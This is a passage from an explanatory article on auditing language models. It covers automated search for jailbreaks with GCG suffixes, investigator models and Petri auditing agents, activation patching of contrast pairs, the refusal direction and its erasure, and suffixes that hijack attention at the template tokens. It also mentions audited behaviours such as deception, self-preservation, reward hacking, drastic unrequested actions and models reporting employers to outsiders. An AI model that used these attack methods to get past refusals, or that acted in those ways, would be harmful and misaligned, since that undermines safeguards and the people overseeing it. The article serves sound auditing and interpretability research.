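# Finding bad behaviour by automated search, then tracing its mechanism inside the model

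## From an eliciting prompt to a mechanism

Auditing a language model means checking whether it does things its developers or users would not want, such as helping with a request it ought to refuse or obeying an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Some audits now combine the two. An automated search first finds an input on which the model misbehaves. The auditor then compares the internal states on that input with those on a similar input where the model behaves well, and looks for the part of the computation that accounts for the difference.

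An input on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour is an eliciting input, and one on which it does not is a non-eliciting input. The two together form a contrast pair. In these terms the procedure has four steps:

1. Search for an eliciting input, usually with an algorithm or a second language model that proposes candidates and keeps the ones that work.
2. Choose a non-eliciting partner that resembles the eliciting input as closely as possible.
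3. Copy internal states from one run of the model into the other, piece by piece, and record which pieces change the behaviour. This is activation patching.
4. Test the component that patching located on inputs that played no part in the first three steps.

The first step requires a prompt that the model actually fails on, and many prompts that look dangerous don't qualify. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals), cut them by hand to 15,314, and ran each one on eight openly available models. A classifier marked 6,380 of the 122,512 replies, about one in nineteen, as both unsafe and an actual answer to the request. The rest included many refusals, weak failures and borderline cases, which are of little or no use for patching. After ranking the candidates and reading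 the top ones, Canesse and colleagues kept 50 clear failures per model.

### Layers, positions and internal states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the now usual description, in which each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads do part of this computation, carrying information from earlier positions to later ones. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do the rest, working on each position separately.

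The internal states therefore form a grid, with one vector for each combination of layer and position, and researchers describe where something happens in a model by naming a cell or region of that grid. The last position matters most for the output, because the model converts its final-layer vector into scores, called logits, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then chooses the next token according to those scores. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so researchers often use it to measure behaviour.

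### Patching one run with another

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the standard account of the method, which uses three runs of the model. The first run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal states. The second processes a closely matched prompt, "The Colosseum is in", as a baseline. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one place in the network with the state saved there during the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream then uses the replaced state. If the third run ends in "Paris" and the second did not, the state at that place matters for the answer.

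In an audit the two prompts are the contrast pair, and the donor is the run, or the average of several runs, that supplies the copied state. The auditor can copy states from the non-eliciting run into the eliciting run to see whether the misbehaviour stops, or copy in the other direction to see whether it starts. One patch tests one place, so a study repeats the patched run for each layer, each position of interest and many pairs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies models that take images and text together, covers both directions, every layer, each selected position and four strengths of replacement, from a quarter to complete. With 32 layers and ten selected positions, that comes to 2,560 runs for a single pair.

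Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to single attention heads, neurons, or the path between two components. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) covers the same range, from everything at one position down to one neuron, and describes the usual shortcut for large sweeps, which uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do.

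### The patching measure

Patching needs a number for the behaviour. Call it m, and let it be higher the more strongly the model shows the unwanted behaviour. For a model that either helps or refuses, m could be the logit of a word that opens a helpful reply ("Sure") minus the logit of a word that opens a refusal ("Sorry"). The effect of a patch is then

R = (m(eliciting) − m(eliciting, patched)) / (m(eliciting) − m(non-eliciting))

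The denominator is the gap between the two runs, and the numerator is the part of the gap that the patch removed. If R is 0, the patch left m unchanged, and if R is 1, the patched run has the same m as the non-eliciting run. Suppose m is 4 on the eliciting input, −2 on the non-eliciting input, and 1 on the eliciting input with the patch. Then R = (4 − 1) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch removed half the gap.

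Closing half the gap removes much less than half of the behaviour. Because m is a log-odds, "Sure" is about 55 times as likely as "Sorry" when m is 4, and still nearly 3 times as likely when m is 1. A model that always takes the likelier of the two words would keep misbehaving until m fell below zero, which requires an R above two thirds. The flip rate, the share of runs in which an intervention switches the behaviour off (or on), would therefore be zero for this patch. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploration because several components often contribute a little each, and a yes-or-no score misses every one that doesn't cross the threshold alone. They accept yes-or-no scores for confirming a finished hypothesis.

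They also warn that a patch can give a false positive by damaging the model, which pushes the probabilities of different words closer together. With the numbers above, a patch that scrambled the computation until "Sure" and "Sorry" were equally likely would give m = 0 and R = 4/6. That is higher than for the patch that closed half the gap, even though the scrambling would not have located any part of the mechanism. Looking at the two logits separately and reading some of the patched model's text guards against this.

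R is Zhang and Nanda's normalisation with the labels changed. They divide the change in the metric from the corrupted run to the patched run by the difference between the corrupted run and the clean run, which is the donor. Replacing the corrupted run with the eliciting run and reversing the signs of the numerator and denominator gives R. The same ratio appears in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which allows values outside the range 0 to 1, and in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score replies, where 1.0 means that the patch removed the model's preference entirely. What m scores has changed, however. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses it to compare complete answers token by token, because a right and a wrong number can start with the same token. Audits have a similar reason to score more than the first token, since a reply can open with "Sure" and then refuse.

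The direction of copying changes what a result means. R, as defined above, comes from copying non-eliciting states into the eliciting run, and it shows which states the behaviour needs in order to continue. Copying the other way shows which states are enough to start it. Zhang and Nanda tested only one direction and left the comparison for later work; Heimersheim and Nanda argued that the two are not mirror images. Suppose a jailbreak works through two attention heads. If either head alone can carry the effect, replacing one leaves the other to produce it, so R is near 0 for both, but copying either into the non-eliciting run starts the behaviour. If the jailbreak needs both heads at once, replacing either stops it, and copying only one into the non-eliciting run does nothing. An auditor who patches in only one direction can therefore miss the whole mechanism. Real models do contain backup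 components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, making it look less than a third as important as it was.

### Why the partner fixes the question

Patching can locate only the parts of the model that respond to a difference between the two inputs, because everything the inputs share is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and its Italian translation shows where the model tracks the language. Using "The Louvre is in" as the second prompt shows where the model processes the landmark, and using a prompt that asks for the country instead of the city shows which part selects the fact to recall.

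The same holds for misbehaviour. A jailbreak suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that an optimiser has tuned until the model complies with a harmful request. One can pair a request followed by this suffix with the same request followed by a dummy suffix of equal length. Because the request is identical in both, whatever patching locates is due to the suffix. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues gave a small chat model 128 harmful instructions bare, with a working suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how strongly the internal state pointed along a direction associated with refusal. This signal stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the working one. Comparing only the bare request with the working suffix would not have ruled out that any trailing gibberish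 has the same effect. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) likewise pairs a request under a working suffix with the same request under a failing one before copying states between them.

The other partner keeps the jailbreak suffix and swaps the harmful request for a harmless one, so patching traces how the model recognises what kind of request it has received. This pair needs a different m. The model replies helpfully in both runs, so "Sure" minus "Sorry" would hardly differ between them, and the denominator of R would be close to zero, making the ratio meaningless. The auditor has to score something that differs between the runs, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer against that of the harmless one, or an internal signal of harmfulness (Heimersheim and Nanda allow internal quantities as scores). The dummy-suffix pair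 suits an auditor who wants to stop the suffix from working, while the pair with the harmless request suits one who wants to know whether the model still recognises the request as harmful.

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of partner prompt can change which attention heads patching detects. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the small model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had already mapped the attention heads responsible, including three known as name movers. When Zhang and Nanda built the partner by altering the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they altered the first two names instead, almost every variant of patching detected all three.

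They also compared partners made of real text with an easier alternative, adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. With noise, the apparent peak in one well-known experiment on factual recall was two to five times higher than with a swapped word. Noise also disturbed heads that the swap left working normally, probably because such input never occurs in training. They recommend real, matched text, as does later guidance.

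### "This rather than that"

Philosophers call causal claims with this structure contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes accounts in which a cause brings about one outcome rather than another, and a version by Jonathan Schaffer that also contrasts the cause with an alternative. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research which finds that ordinary explanations also answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", often with Q left unstated. Patching supports a claim with contrasts on both sides, that this internal state, rather than the donor's, produces this reply rather than the partner's. It does not support the unqualified claim that the state causes the reply, or any claim about untested partners.

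Researchers have grown stricter about this since the two methodological papers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into three grades, using refusal as their example. If an internal state predicts refusal, an auditor may claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the state changes how often the model refuses, the auditor may claim that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. Claiming what a particular jailbroken prompt would have produced under a different internal state requires a third grade of evidence, which covers only that one run.

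A component can also pass the patching test without being where the behaviour originates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy network that uses an early attention head and a later neuron to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Copying the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already contains the head's contribution. Sun and colleagues argue that in real models, too, a module that looks decisive under patching may only collect or amplify signals from earlier components. They propose transplanting weights between two versions of a model instead, which an auditor can do only if they have a closely related model that lacks the behaviour.

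Canesse and colleagues offer the most developed design for the fourth step. For each prompt on which a model failed, they generate 29 neighbours: 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, changes of spelling or punctuation), five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reuse the alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless prompts. They tried four methods that suppress a behaviour by adding or scaling directions in the model's internal state, without a donor run. They found that a method could leave scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged while causing severe over-refusal of the harmless neighbours. The same design applies to patching. If a component accounts for a failure, intervening on it should also stop the reworded versions of the failure without changing how the model responds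 to the harmless lookalikes.

### Tools that only read

Patching changes a model's internal state and observes the effect, while reading methods inspect that state without changing it. *PatchLens* (2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, makes this distinction. Three reading tools recur in recent audits, and *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of all three.

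A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's internal state into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Many latents respond to something a person can name, and a language model usually writes the labels. The auditor picks token positions and gets the most active latents at each, with their labels.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The auditor selects a stretch of the transcript and asks, for example, what goal the internal states in that stretch reflect.

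A natural-language autoencoder turns a single internal state into a free-form description, without taking a question as input. The auditor gets a paragraph for each chosen position.

None of the three shows by itself that the model uses what the tool reports. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measures this gap. Researchers usually select SAE latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then intervene on them. In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose after the fact as an illustration, a model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that ranked first by observation barely changed the probability, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from a simple statistical fit to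 the observed activity got the direction of the effect right in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for gradient estimates of the intervention itself. A latent's label is a good source of hypotheses for the third step of the pipeline, but researchers still have to test them by patching.

Patching therefore gives the stronger evidence, but only to an auditor who already has a contrast pair and so can already produce the behaviour on demand. That auditor could instead delete a sentence from the prompt, rerun the model and see whether the behaviour goes away, without examining the internals. The evidence so far is divided on what the internal step adds to this. Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the three reading tools gave any uplift (a gain over the same auditor working without the tool) in predicting how prompt edits would change naturally occurring behaviours. Tools of the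 same kinds had given clear uplift in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

The other difficulty is that the search, the first step, may find nothing. There is then no eliciting run to patch, and R is undefined. From the outside, an auditor can't tell whether the model never misbehaves or the search missed its misbehaviour. Reading tools still run, since they need only some input and the states it produces, but there is no contrast to show which of their many findings matter. What can an auditor still learn from the inside of a model that has shown no sign of misbehaviour?

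## What automated search returns, and how a partner input is found for it

A search can return a line of gibberish, a prompt that reads as if a person wrote it, or a conversation of thirty turns with simulated tools. The second step of the pipeline is to choose a non-eliciting partner, and its difficulty depends on the form of the result. It is easier for gibberish, which has an obvious partner, than for a long conversation, which has hardly any. Ordinary users hold long conversations and never type optimised gibberish, so the failures that matter most in practice tend to be the hardest to patch.

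### Suffixes and their dummies

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe GCG, a widely used method for finding jailbreak suffixes, as a search for the string that, placed after a harmful request, makes an agreeing reply such as "Sure, here's how to ..." as probable as possible. The objective covers only these opening words, but it works because a model that has begun by agreeing often goes on to comply.

The natural partner is again the same request with a dummy suffix of equal length, such as a row of exclamation marks. The request and the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts before the reply are then at the same positions in both runs, so every position in one run has a matching position in the other to patch with.

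An auditor with many suffixes can use a failed suffix as the partner input, which is stricter than a row of exclamation marks because the failed suffix is optimised gibberish too. Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60%, so the same request often appears both with suffixes that worked and with suffixes that failed. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1. The researchers counted 0.65 or more as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure, excluded the replies in between, and patched 300 pairs that shared a request.

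### Investigator models

Gibberish is easy to detect and block. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts in ordinary language instead. They trained a language model, the investigator, to write a prompt that should make the target model produce a reply the auditor specifies.

Li and colleagues first trained the investigator as a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from the target's reply. Working out which prompt led to a reply is hard, but collecting training pairs only requires running the target on existing prompts and recording its replies. In an experiment on ordinary web text, they used a million such pairs, with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, as both the target and the starting point for the investigator. The investigator's prompts were on the right subject but often failed to produce the exact reply.

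Reinforcement learning then improves the guesses. The investigator writes several prompts for the same reply, and Li and colleagues rank them by p(y | x), the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x. They then use direct preference optimisation to train the investigator on pairs of prompts, so that it favours the better one in each pair. This raised the success rate but made the prompts less varied, and some runs learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired words.

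The last step, which takes its name from the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm, pushes for new kinds of prompt. It repeats the reinforcement learning with a changed reward:

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here q is the investigator built up over earlier rounds, so the second term lowers the reward of any prompt that this investigator would already have written. Suppose λ is 0.5, its value in the web-text experiment, and take some invented log-probabilities. A "repeat after me" prompt has log p = −2, and the earlier investigator writes such prompts readily, so log q = −5. Its reward is −2 + 2.5 = 0.5. A new kind of prompt elicits the reply less reliably, with log p = −6, but the earlier investigator would almost never write it, so log q = −40 and the reward is −6 + 20 = 14. Training therefore moves towards the new kind of prompt, and the investigator from the new round is added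 to a mixture with the earlier ones. To elicit "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator from a later round wrote the start of a supposed J.K. Rowling quotation and left the target model to finish it. Entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.90 for the reverse model, 0.40 after reinforcement learning and 1.43 for the full mixture.

Li and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and an 85% hallucination rate. The 100% is for 50 requests put to Llama-3.1 8B, counting the best of 25 prompts for each. They graded the attacks with a GPT-4 prompt that they acknowledge produces some false positives. The investigator that reached 100% did not include the Frank-Wolfe step. The full version reached 98% and the reverse model alone 42%, so the Frank-Wolfe step added variety but did not raise the success rate.

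For hallucinations, the targets were 3,600 descriptions built from common misconceptions. Because a description is not an exact reply, one model first wrote a reply that fitted it, and the investigator then wrote a prompt meant to produce that reply. The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the targets, again with 25 tries each. Supervised training alone succeeded on 81.7%, so the later steps added only 3.5 percentage points.

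### Making a partner for a fluent prompt

A fluent prompt has no attachment that can be separated from the request and swapped for a dummy, so the auditor has to make the partner input.

One way to find a partner input is to edit the prompt as little as possible until the misbehaviour stops. One prompt that Li and colleagues found tells the model to play a criminal mastermind and dictates the first words of its reply. An auditor could remove each part in turn, filling the gap with neutral words of equal length so that later positions still line up. If the model refuses only when the dictated opening is missing, the original prompt and the version without the opening form a pair that isolates the opening.

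Another way to find a partner input is to keep the failed attempts. An investigator produces many of them, because its training consists of sorting prompts for the same reply into winners and losers. A losing prompt is written for the same reply in the same style, so it is a better match than an unrelated harmless question. But the auditor can't use these pairs as they are, because a winner only has to do better than its loser, so both prompts may elicit the behaviour, or neither may. The wording also differs throughout, so only the fixed tokens before the reply line up exactly.

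Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, use the original request as the jailbreak's partner. This is the plain request that the model refused before someone rewrote it as a jailbreak. The two prompts can differ in length and structure, so they resample the request's tokens to match the jailbreak's length. If the request has 12 tokens and the jailbreak has 60, the state of each request token serves as the donor for five jailbreak tokens. If the request is longer, they skip some of its tokens. The fixed tokens before the reply match one to one.

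They then look for the fewest changes that bring the refusal back. They measure the distance between the two runs as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between their predictions for the first token of the reply. For each token position i of the jailbreak and each direction v from a sparse autoencoder, they estimate the effect of a patch as

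d(i, v) = (∇KL · v) × ((h_request − h_jailbreak) · v)

where the h's are the two runs' states at matching positions. The first factor is how fast the distance changes as the jailbreak's state moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move it. The most negative d marks the patch that should bring the two predictions closest together. Kumar and Ahuja apply it, recompute all the estimates, and repeat. On a Llama chat model this restored refusal after six changes on average, while earlier methods, adapted to the same task, generally failed even after 20.

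Kumar and Ahuja match tokens by stretching one prompt. They call this scheme arbitrary, but found no significant difference when they tried others. This is reassuring for later layers, where the effective changes fell almost entirely on punctuation and on the fixed tokens, which correspond exactly. In earlier layers, the most important changes fell on the words of the request, where the correspondence is a guess.

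### Auditing agents

An auditing agent holds a whole conversation with the target model, whereas suffixes and investigator prompts are single messages. Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025) starts from a seed instruction, a paragraph in which a person describes a scenario to try. In one seed, the target advises a wealth-management firm and finds a file showing that, from tomorrow, new instructions will make it favour high-risk investments. An auditor model uses the seed to invent the user, system prompt, tools and tool outputs, then talks to the target. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation.

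The pilot ran 111 seeds on 14 target models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Anthropic warns that the average scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, because many seeds don't try to elicit the behaviour being scored. It recommends using the tool to find transcripts worth a closer look.

The main aim of later versions was to make the scenarios look less like tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the number of seeds to 181 and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the classifier and edited seeds produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic then handed the third version to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, with an add-on that runs audits under a model's real system prompt and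 surrounding software. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation gives a default limit of 30 turns.

Petri needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but patching what it finds also requires the model's weights and a partner input. Changing one fact in the seed doesn't supply a contrast pair, because Petri's auditor writes each conversation afresh and two transcripts from nearly identical seeds differ in hundreds of places. It does identify features of a scenario that change the rate of a behaviour. Anthropic used this method to study why models report their employers' apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. In one variant, the company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean, and models still sometimes reported it, though less often than real wrongdoing.

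Rollbacks give a closer pair. The abandoned branch and the new one share every token until they split, so if the target refused in the first and complied in the second, the cause is what the auditor wrote after the split. The auditor's messages in the two branches still differ in wording and length, and the differences grow with each turn. Resending the successful branch with one sentence replaced, and comparing only the target's next reply, would give a stricter pair.

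### Why long runs resist patching

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that this difficulty goes beyond finding matching text. Patching assumes a fixed input, with two nearly identical prompts whose positions line up. An agent's input changes after every action, as the history grows and the environment responds, so no two steps share a baseline. If a wrong decision does no visible harm for several steps, the auditor patches the step where the failure appeared and misses the one where it began. Part of the cause can also lie outside the model, because the same computation may succeed on one web page and fail on another.

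The argument's case study is about web agents that try to use page elements that aren't there. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, and the model had to choose one. It took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular used car on a dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

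The valid and the invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so none formed pairs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by taking steps with a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose another valid one. When both runs continued, the model chose the same action at the next step in only 28.1% of cases. The pages the two runs reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means both pages use exactly the same words.

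The 38% are still useful for the first step, before the runs diverge. The two inputs in each pair then have the same page, task and history and differ in one entry of a list, so they make a good contrast pair for that step. They can't be used to explain anything that develops over several steps.

Aghzal and colleagues also patched within single steps, using random noise instead of a partner input. When the model had written "Search", scrambling the action list reduced the probability of that word to 0.325, while scrambling the task description left it at 0.672. Restoring clean states recovered up to 0.36, at the last of the model's 28 layers. By that layer, the state used to pick the next word already contains the choice, so recovery there reveals little about how the model made it. The experiment also showed that the list mattered, but not which property of it did. On half of the valid steps,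 the agent had used the same value before and could copy it from its history when noise hid the list.

Interventions on particular attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9% of invented actions. Aghzal and colleagues got much better results without matched pairs by training a simple classifier to separate the internal states of the two groups of steps, then pushing the state along the direction it had learned. This corrected 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. When they presented the action list as numbered lines instead of JSON, a structured data format, the correction rate fell to 58%, so the direction was partly tied to the format. The study covers one small model and one kind of failure, and other agent failures may be easier to localise.

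### Selection bias

A search keeps the inputs that score highest on its objective. These are the inputs that were easiest to find and that elicit the behaviour most strongly, so they are not a fair sample of the inputs on which the model misbehaves in ordinary use. An auditor who patches them may therefore find the mechanism of the attack, while the behaviour in ordinary use depends on something else.

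The objective of Li and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how strong this effect can be. It adds up the log-probability of the reply, a bonus for variety with weight β₁, and a penalty for unnatural prompts with weight β₂. When both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x), that is, how common the prompt is times how reliably it elicits the reply. That would be a fair sample, at least if the target model's own sense of which texts are common matches what users write. For other weights, the ideal proportions become

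[p(y | x) × p(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

In the web-text experiment, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. To see the effect of these weights, suppose an ordinary question elicits the reply 1% of the time, and a contrived prompt that is a million times rarer elicits it 50% of the time. With both weights at 1, the investigator would write the ordinary question 20,000 times as often as the contrived prompt. With 0.6 and 0.1, it would write the contrived prompt about 68 times as often as the ordinary question. Real training only approximates these ratios, but a search that rewards reliable elicitation this heavily will mostly return contrived prompts.

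For example, Li and colleagues show a hallucination where the target misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of someone who has been bitten and is changing, and the model played along, describing an enzyme in vampire saliva that alters DNA. An auditor who patched this run would probably learn how the model joins in with a story, which has little to do with why it might repeat a misconception to someone who sincerely asks. Suffixes have a similar problem. Their objective rewards only the opening of the reply, so patching may lead to the part of the model that determines that opening.

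With auditing agents, the bias enters through the scenarios and the auditor's writing style. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. If the partner is a real conversation, patching may pick up this style along with the misbehaviour. An attempt by the same auditor that failed to elicit the misbehaviour is a better partner because it has the same quirks. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how hard it is to tell Petri transcripts from real use, in audits for reward hacking (gaming a task's tests instead of doing the task). Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri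 audit realism* reports no such gain from giving the auditor more lifelike user prompts. It presents evidence that the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations gave the audits away.

How much this distorts the findings is less clear. Kissane and colleagues made coding audits more realistic and found no significant change in the rate of reward hacking, which is evidence against a large bias there. But in Anthropic's second version of Petri, several models took fewer drastic, unrequested actions once the scenarios became more realistic, apparently because some of them overlooked temptations that were now less obvious. Neither result settles whether the same mechanism causes misbehaviour in more and less realistic scenarios, since different mechanisms can produce misbehaviour at the same rate.

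An auditor can test that directly by patching several kinds of eliciting input separately. The rounds of the Frank-Wolfe step provide different kinds. If a role-play prompt, a "repeat after me" prompt and an ordinary question all lead to the same component, the component probably belongs to the behaviour. Kumar and Ahuja expect that different kinds of input often won't lead to the same component. They cite studies in which jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, and another in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

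## Optimized jailbreak suffixes traced to the tokens before the reply

Template tokens are the fixed tokens that a chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply. In the format of Google's Gemma models, they are a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens the model's turn, the word "model" and two line breaks. These tokens are the same for every request, but by the time the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of them, attention has moved information about the request into their internal states. Research on refusals and research on jailbreak suffixes have both led to these tokens.

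### The refusal direction

The work on refusals came first. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at every layer and every template token, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

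Each combination of layer and template token gives its own r, so a model with 26 layers and five template tokens has 130 candidates. They tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind. The refusal direction is the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

To erase it, they removed from every internal state x the part that lies along the direction:

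x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Take a state with only two numbers, x = (5, 10), and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 3 + 8 = 11, so x′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), and the dot product of x′ with r̂ is zero. With the direction erased at all layers and positions, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect, and a Gemma model then declined to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. The method resembles patching with an average of many runs as the donor, except that it changes the state along one direction and leaves the rest alone.

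The results from Arditi and colleagues also suggest that the direction doesn't account for all of refusal in every model. After they edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to erase the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models' results hardly differed between the two conditions. It also isn't clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal" to describe its effect and allow that it might represent something like harm or danger.

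Arditi and colleagues then asked how a working suffix lowers the refusal signal, using the same single suffix and small model (Qwen 1.8B) as in the earlier comparison with random suffixes. They projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most. On a harmful request, these heads normally attend from the last token to the request. When the working suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. A random suffix of equal length had much less effect on either. They described this shift in attention as hijacking. They observed the heads without intervening on them, and they say that one suffix on one model can't support a general account of how suffixes work.

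### Cutting the suffix off from the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues had far more data, with the 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests on Gemma-2-2B described in the previous section. The suffixes are less independent than their number suggests, because they come from 300 optimisation runs and include intermediate versions saved during those runs. The main experiments use Gemma, with checks on a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model.

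In these models, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a suffix that comes after the request can't change the internal states of the request's tokens. It can still affect the reply by two routes. The template tokens before the reply can take in information from the suffix, or the reply's tokens can attend to the suffix directly. Deleting the suffix blocks both routes, so it can't separate their effects.

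Attention knockout can stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix while still letting the reply attend to it. For each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position, and the weights add up to 1. A knockout sets the weights between chosen positions to zero and scales up the rest so they still add up to 1. Suppose a head at the last template token gives 0.6 of its attention to the suffix, 0.3 to the request and 0.1 to the start of the prompt. Knocking out its attention to the suffix leaves 0.75 for the request and 0.25 for the start of the prompt.

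When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens, attacks that had succeeded almost always failed. The direct route from the suffix to the reply was therefore rarely enough to sustain the jailbreak.

The states at the template tokens keep influencing the reply after its opening words. Ben-Tov and colleagues pre-filled the reply with agreement and repeated the knockout, and the attack still usually failed. If the template tokens only determined the agreeing opening, which is what the search rewards a suffix for producing, pre-filling that opening should have restored the attack. The result partly answers the earlier worry that patching a suffix would locate only whatever determines the opening.

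Like noise, a knockout can mislead by damaging the model. The grader scores a reply by how far it helps with the harmful request, so a garbled answer counts as a failed attack just as a refusal does. Evidence from interventions that make the model comply is less exposed to this problem, because a damaged model will seldom produce a coherent and useful harmful answer.

### Copying the template states into a failed attack

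That evidence comes from patching the 300 pairs, each a successful and a failed attack on the same request. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the successful run's states at the template tokens into the failed run, and in more than half of the pairs the failed attack then succeeded. The failed run still contained its original suffix, so the copied states had to overcome whatever that suffix contributed to the reply.

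The knockout indicates that the attack depends on the flow into the template tokens, and the patching indicates that the states there are usually enough for it to work. Few localization studies have both kinds of evidence. The direct route may also contribute, since a minority of pairs didn't flip.

The patching result has the same weakness as the web-agent experiment. Copying the late-layer state at the last template token can carry over a choice the donor run had already made. If the patch transferred only "Sure", it would reveal little about where the attack works, even if it appeared to locate the mechanism. The pre-filling experiment makes this less likely, because attacks that had lost access to the template usually still failed when the reply was started with an agreeing opening.

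### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix universal if it works on many requests. They asked whether the flow of information into the template tokens explains why suffixes differ so widely in universality. To test this, they needed to measure how much of a template token's new information comes from the suffix.

The output of an attention layer at one position is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token through each head. The dominance score takes the vectors that come from the suffix and uses a dot product to measure how much of the resulting state they account for. In simplified form, with u for the whole sum and s for the suffix's part of it,

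D = (s · u) / (u · u)

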